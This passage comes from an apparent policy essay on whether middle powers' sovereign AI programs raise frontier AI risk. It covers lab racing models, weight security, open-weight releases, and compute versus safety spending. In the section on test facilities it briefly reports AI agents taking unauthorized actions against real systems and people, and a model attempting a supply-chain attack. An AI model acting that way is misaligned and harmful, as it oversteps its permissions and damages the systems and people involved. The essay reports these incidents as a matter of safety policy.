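A joint lab's effect on the race depends on whether it replaces existing labs. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies start with a pilot project, expand it, and then merge the remaining frontier projects into it. That would leave fewer competitors and concentrate training at a few heavily guarded sites. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. But middle powers acting alone could not absorb OpenAI or Google, so their lab would be a fourth competitor and would raise the modeled risk from 75 to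 81 percent.

Supporters of a joint lab might answer that its founders could write safety duties into its charter. Of these duties, a limit on the lab's own speed would help least. In Gan's model, when one lab holds back, its rivals only partly slow down, and each lab gains by breaking a voluntary pledge. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, has a similar weakness because it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties.

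A duty to publish safety research looks more useful, because every lab could apply the findings. If the findings made safety research everywhere 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 63 percent, provided the labs kept to the same pace. In the model, however, they would speed up in response, and the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Three-quarters of the benefit would remain, which is a good result for a duty that places little burden on the lab.

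No middle-power frontier lab has worked under such a charter, so nobody knows whether managers would follow one after falling behind. EFAI could provide the first evidence if its members give it duties of this kind before it starts work in 2027.

### Where the weights are kept

Anyone who steals a model's weights can strip out the safeguards and run it without the developer's knowledge. Belfield (2024) cites RAND's scale of five security levels. A developer at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Only the top levels are meant to stop the best-resourced states. No company had reached the third level at the time.

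More sites raise the chance of theft. If three sites each faced an independent 5 percent yearly chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be 14 percent. A fourth site with weaker security and a 15 percent chance would raise it to 27 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but one poorly secured new site can add about as much risk as all the established sites combined.

Nobody currently has much reason to steal a national model, since stronger ones are free to download. Sovereignty policies add more risk by spreading the weights of American models, because a law that requires local processing can put another copy of a model in the country. Each copy adds a site to secure and staff to vet. Governments that require local processing could reduce the risk of theft by setting a security standard for the site, which would also protect their citizens' data.

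Public supercomputers face a different problem because they exist to be shared. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), which comes from the project behind Britain's Isambard-AI, describes how to give researchers from many institutions secure access. "Zero trust" means the system checks every user and request, even from inside the network. This is sensible for a university machine, but there is little public evidence of how well any national program would protect valuable model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

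### Publishing the weights

National programs often make their models freely available. SK Telecom released A.X K1 under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, according to CNAS. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) judge that the Korean model the government dropped was the best open model from outside China.

How much danger a state-backed open model adds depends on what attackers can already download. Chinese open models are stronger than Korean ones, so a criminal gains little from a Korean model. The Chinese models are also good enough to do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that one of them, GLM-5.3, could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, a state-backed model might become the strongest one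 available to attackers. Taxpayers would then be funding a model that makes attacks easier, and the case for testing it before release would be much stronger.

Developers can make an open model less dangerous by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. The UK AI Security Institute tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026. The filtering removed dangerous abilities and left useful ones largely intact, but further training might restore the dangerous ones. A government should therefore want someone to try to undo the safeguards before a model is released.

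South Korea's program does not seem to have made this a central requirement. In the second round, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgment for 35 and user ratings for 25. Safety had no separate score, though LG earned some credit for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI. According to Digital Today, LG said its own ethics committee had verified the safety of its earlier model, K-EXAONE. The ministry already funds these teams and South Korea has a safety institute, so the ministry could require the institute to test each model as a condition of the next round of funding.

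### Compute budgets and safety budgets

Governments spend far more on computing power than on checking whether AI is safe, but the gap varies a great deal.

| Government | Public compute | AI safety | Compute spending per unit of safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £1 billion over five years | £66 million a year | 3 |
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years | C$50 million over five years | 40 |
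| India | ₹4,563 crore | ₹20 crore | 220 |
| EU | €1 billion committed to gigafactories | About €27 million over five years | 37 |

The British figures come from the UK AI Security Institute and the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). The Canadian figures come from the 2024 federal budget, and the Indian figures from the computing and "safe and trusted AI" lines of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024. The EU has no comparable safety institute, so its figure is based on an assumed cost of €150,000 a year for each of the 36 people who supervise frontier models at the AI Office. It omits other staff and outside evaluators. If the EU provides all €10 billion of public money planned for the gigafactories, the EU's ratio would be about 370.

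In 2024, a group of researchers led by Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In the table, safety's share of the combined spending is about 25 percent in Britain, between 2 and 3 percent in Canada and the EU, and less than half a percent in India. The comparison is a little harsh, because the benchmark was meant mainly for organizations developing advanced AI. A government that paid for a frontier model would need safety research on that scale, but one that paid for a cluster to translate tax forms would not.

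These ratios do not show that compute spending took money away from safety. Canada funded its safety institute in the same package as its computing, and India's safety money is part of its sovereign AI program. Without the enthusiasm for sovereign AI, both governments might have spent less on safety. Because the imbalance is so large, small transfers would greatly increase safety budgets. If India moved 1 percent of its computing money to safety, its safety budget would more than triple.

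Skilled people are harder to find than money, and a well-funded sovereign lab could hire away a country's safety testers even if no one cut the safety budget. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff, but its whole annual budget would pay for only 11 to 18 people at the $5–8 million a year that Leicht budgets for each senior researcher at a joint lab. No existing program pays enough to hire testers away on a large scale.

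### Public machines for safety researchers

Britain has already given safety researchers time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,400 Nvidia chips. The institute has priority access to the national program that includes the machine, and it shares its time with outside researchers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), from the alignment group Geodesic Research, credits the institute for access to the machine and says the work was "made possible only by" this support. The group's funding came from philanthropy, and OpenAI and Anthropic also supported it with credits for using their models.

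Other safety researchers depend on the industry for computing. The UK government says the institute's Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million, as well as up to £5 million in computing credits. The credits are for Amazon's cloud, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft later joined the project's backers, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

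At $5 per chip-hour, the credits would buy about 1.3 million hours, slightly less than the 1.4 million a single project can request through *AIRR compute opportunity*, an open call for time on Isambard-AI from UKRI, the national research funder. The call's priority areas include nuclear fusion, materials and medical research but not safety, which could be added at no cost. A 2025 call from the government's Sovereign AI program didn't list safety either, though a safety project might have qualified under "fundamental AI research". Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund also get time on Isambard-AI (University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*).

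Public machines cannot match the computing power that companies could devote to safety. If a lab with 3 million chips used 5 percent of them for safety research, that would be 150,000 chips, about 28 times as many as Isambard has. The 5 percent figure is the reference case in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), not a measurement. Public computing is useful mainly because it lets researchers study a company's weaknesses without asking that company for computing power.

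In the same paper's model, early safety research is worth more because the knowledge it produces protects every later, more capable model. Moving compute from customers to safety research, much of it early in the takeoff period, cuts the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting risk. These inputs are also illustrative. But if the most dangerous systems are only a few years away, an allocation on a machine that is already running is worth more than a larger one on a gigafactory that opens in 2028.

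### Testing and defending at home

A government's ownership of a test facility does not oblige developers to bring their models to it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when a lab refuses the UK institute early access, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. A short law could require disclosure of such refusals without forcing any company to cooperate. Testers in most other countries have no more power. In the survey of twenty jurisdictions, which covers rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reports, only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on what they found.

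Test facilities can also cause harm. In July 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents had taken nineteen unauthorized actions against real systems and people in ten of its test runs. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). If a dozen countries set up institutes to test powerful agents, each will need good containment, and some will have much less experience than Britain, so shared facilities might be safer.

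Domestic machines also help with cyber defense, which Woodward and Rogoyski think increasingly depends on access to frontier AI. The Firefox result shows why, since an attacker can now use a fix to attack users who have not yet installed it. A power company with a capable model on local machines could check its own code and test fixes faster, without sending sensitive details abroad. Its neighbors would benefit too, because attackers often use one compromised network to reach others. Better defenses limit the damage from misuse, but they do not stop a lab from losing control of its own system.

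### Could a weaker country have any say?

The main argument for accepting some extra risk is that a poor or dependent country will have no influence over AI safety. Astralis Foundation argues that once AI does most mental work, a country will need reliable access to frontier models to have a relevant economy, a working security apparatus and sovereignty. It notes that economists put the threshold for "explosive" growth at about 30 percent a year. If a leading country grew that fast while a middle power with an economy of equal size kept growing at 2 percent, the middle power's economy would be less than a third as large as the leader's after five years.

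A shrinking share of the world economy would weaken the tools that middle powers use today to make AI safer. American companies obey the EU's rules because they want to sell in its market, and they would care less if that market became a small part of the world economy. Britain's AI Security Institute needs tax revenue to pay its staff. Safety campaigners who ignore growth could end up with good laws that developers have no reason to follow.

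The case for adopting AI is much stronger than the case for building it. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues, as Leicht and Ball do, that countries such as Britain and Canada should focus on deploying AI, and it treats safety as a condition of public trust. That approach would protect their economic weight without adding another frontier developer. A national model or cluster helps only if it makes adoption faster or safer.

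A strong country might not use its influence for safety, either. Experts at a June 2026 workshop observed that sovereignty debates rarely focus on catastrophic risks that cross borders, according to Stanford FSI's summary, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. Governments worried more about dependence, and the Fable cutoff reinforced this. Foreign officials talked mostly about Washington's "kill switch" and less about what the model could do.

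Stanford FSI sees room for a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. It would work best with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. But many governments do not trust American guarantees, and many see catastrophic risk as remote. Sovereign programs now mostly lack a selfish reason to spend money on safety, and such a bargain would provide one.

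### What would change the verdict

For now, sovereign programs barely affect the risks of frontier AI. Evidence that they raise those risks would most likely come from South Korea. If the ministry concentrates its chips on one company and that company's next model scores within a few points of the leaders, the racing argument will apply to a real program. Even stronger evidence would be an American lab citing a middle power's model as a reason to shorten its testing, or the theft of frontier weights from a site that existed because of a localization law.

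Safety conditions would make sovereign funding safer if governments enforced them. A ministry could withhold the last part of a grant until its safety institute had tested the model, and could publish the results. The strongest evidence of enforcement would be a ministry delaying the release of a national champion's model after it failed those tests. A condition that has never delayed a payment or a release may have no effect.

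Records of computing time would also help show whether sovereignty programs divert resources from safety. Britain could publish how many of Isambard-AI's hours go to safety research each year, and gigafactory operators could do the same. The worry about diversion would look mistaken if safety's share of hours, staff and money held steady as computing capacity grew. If compute budgets doubled while safety institutes lost researchers to national labs, the worry would be justified, even if no official had chosen compute over safety.
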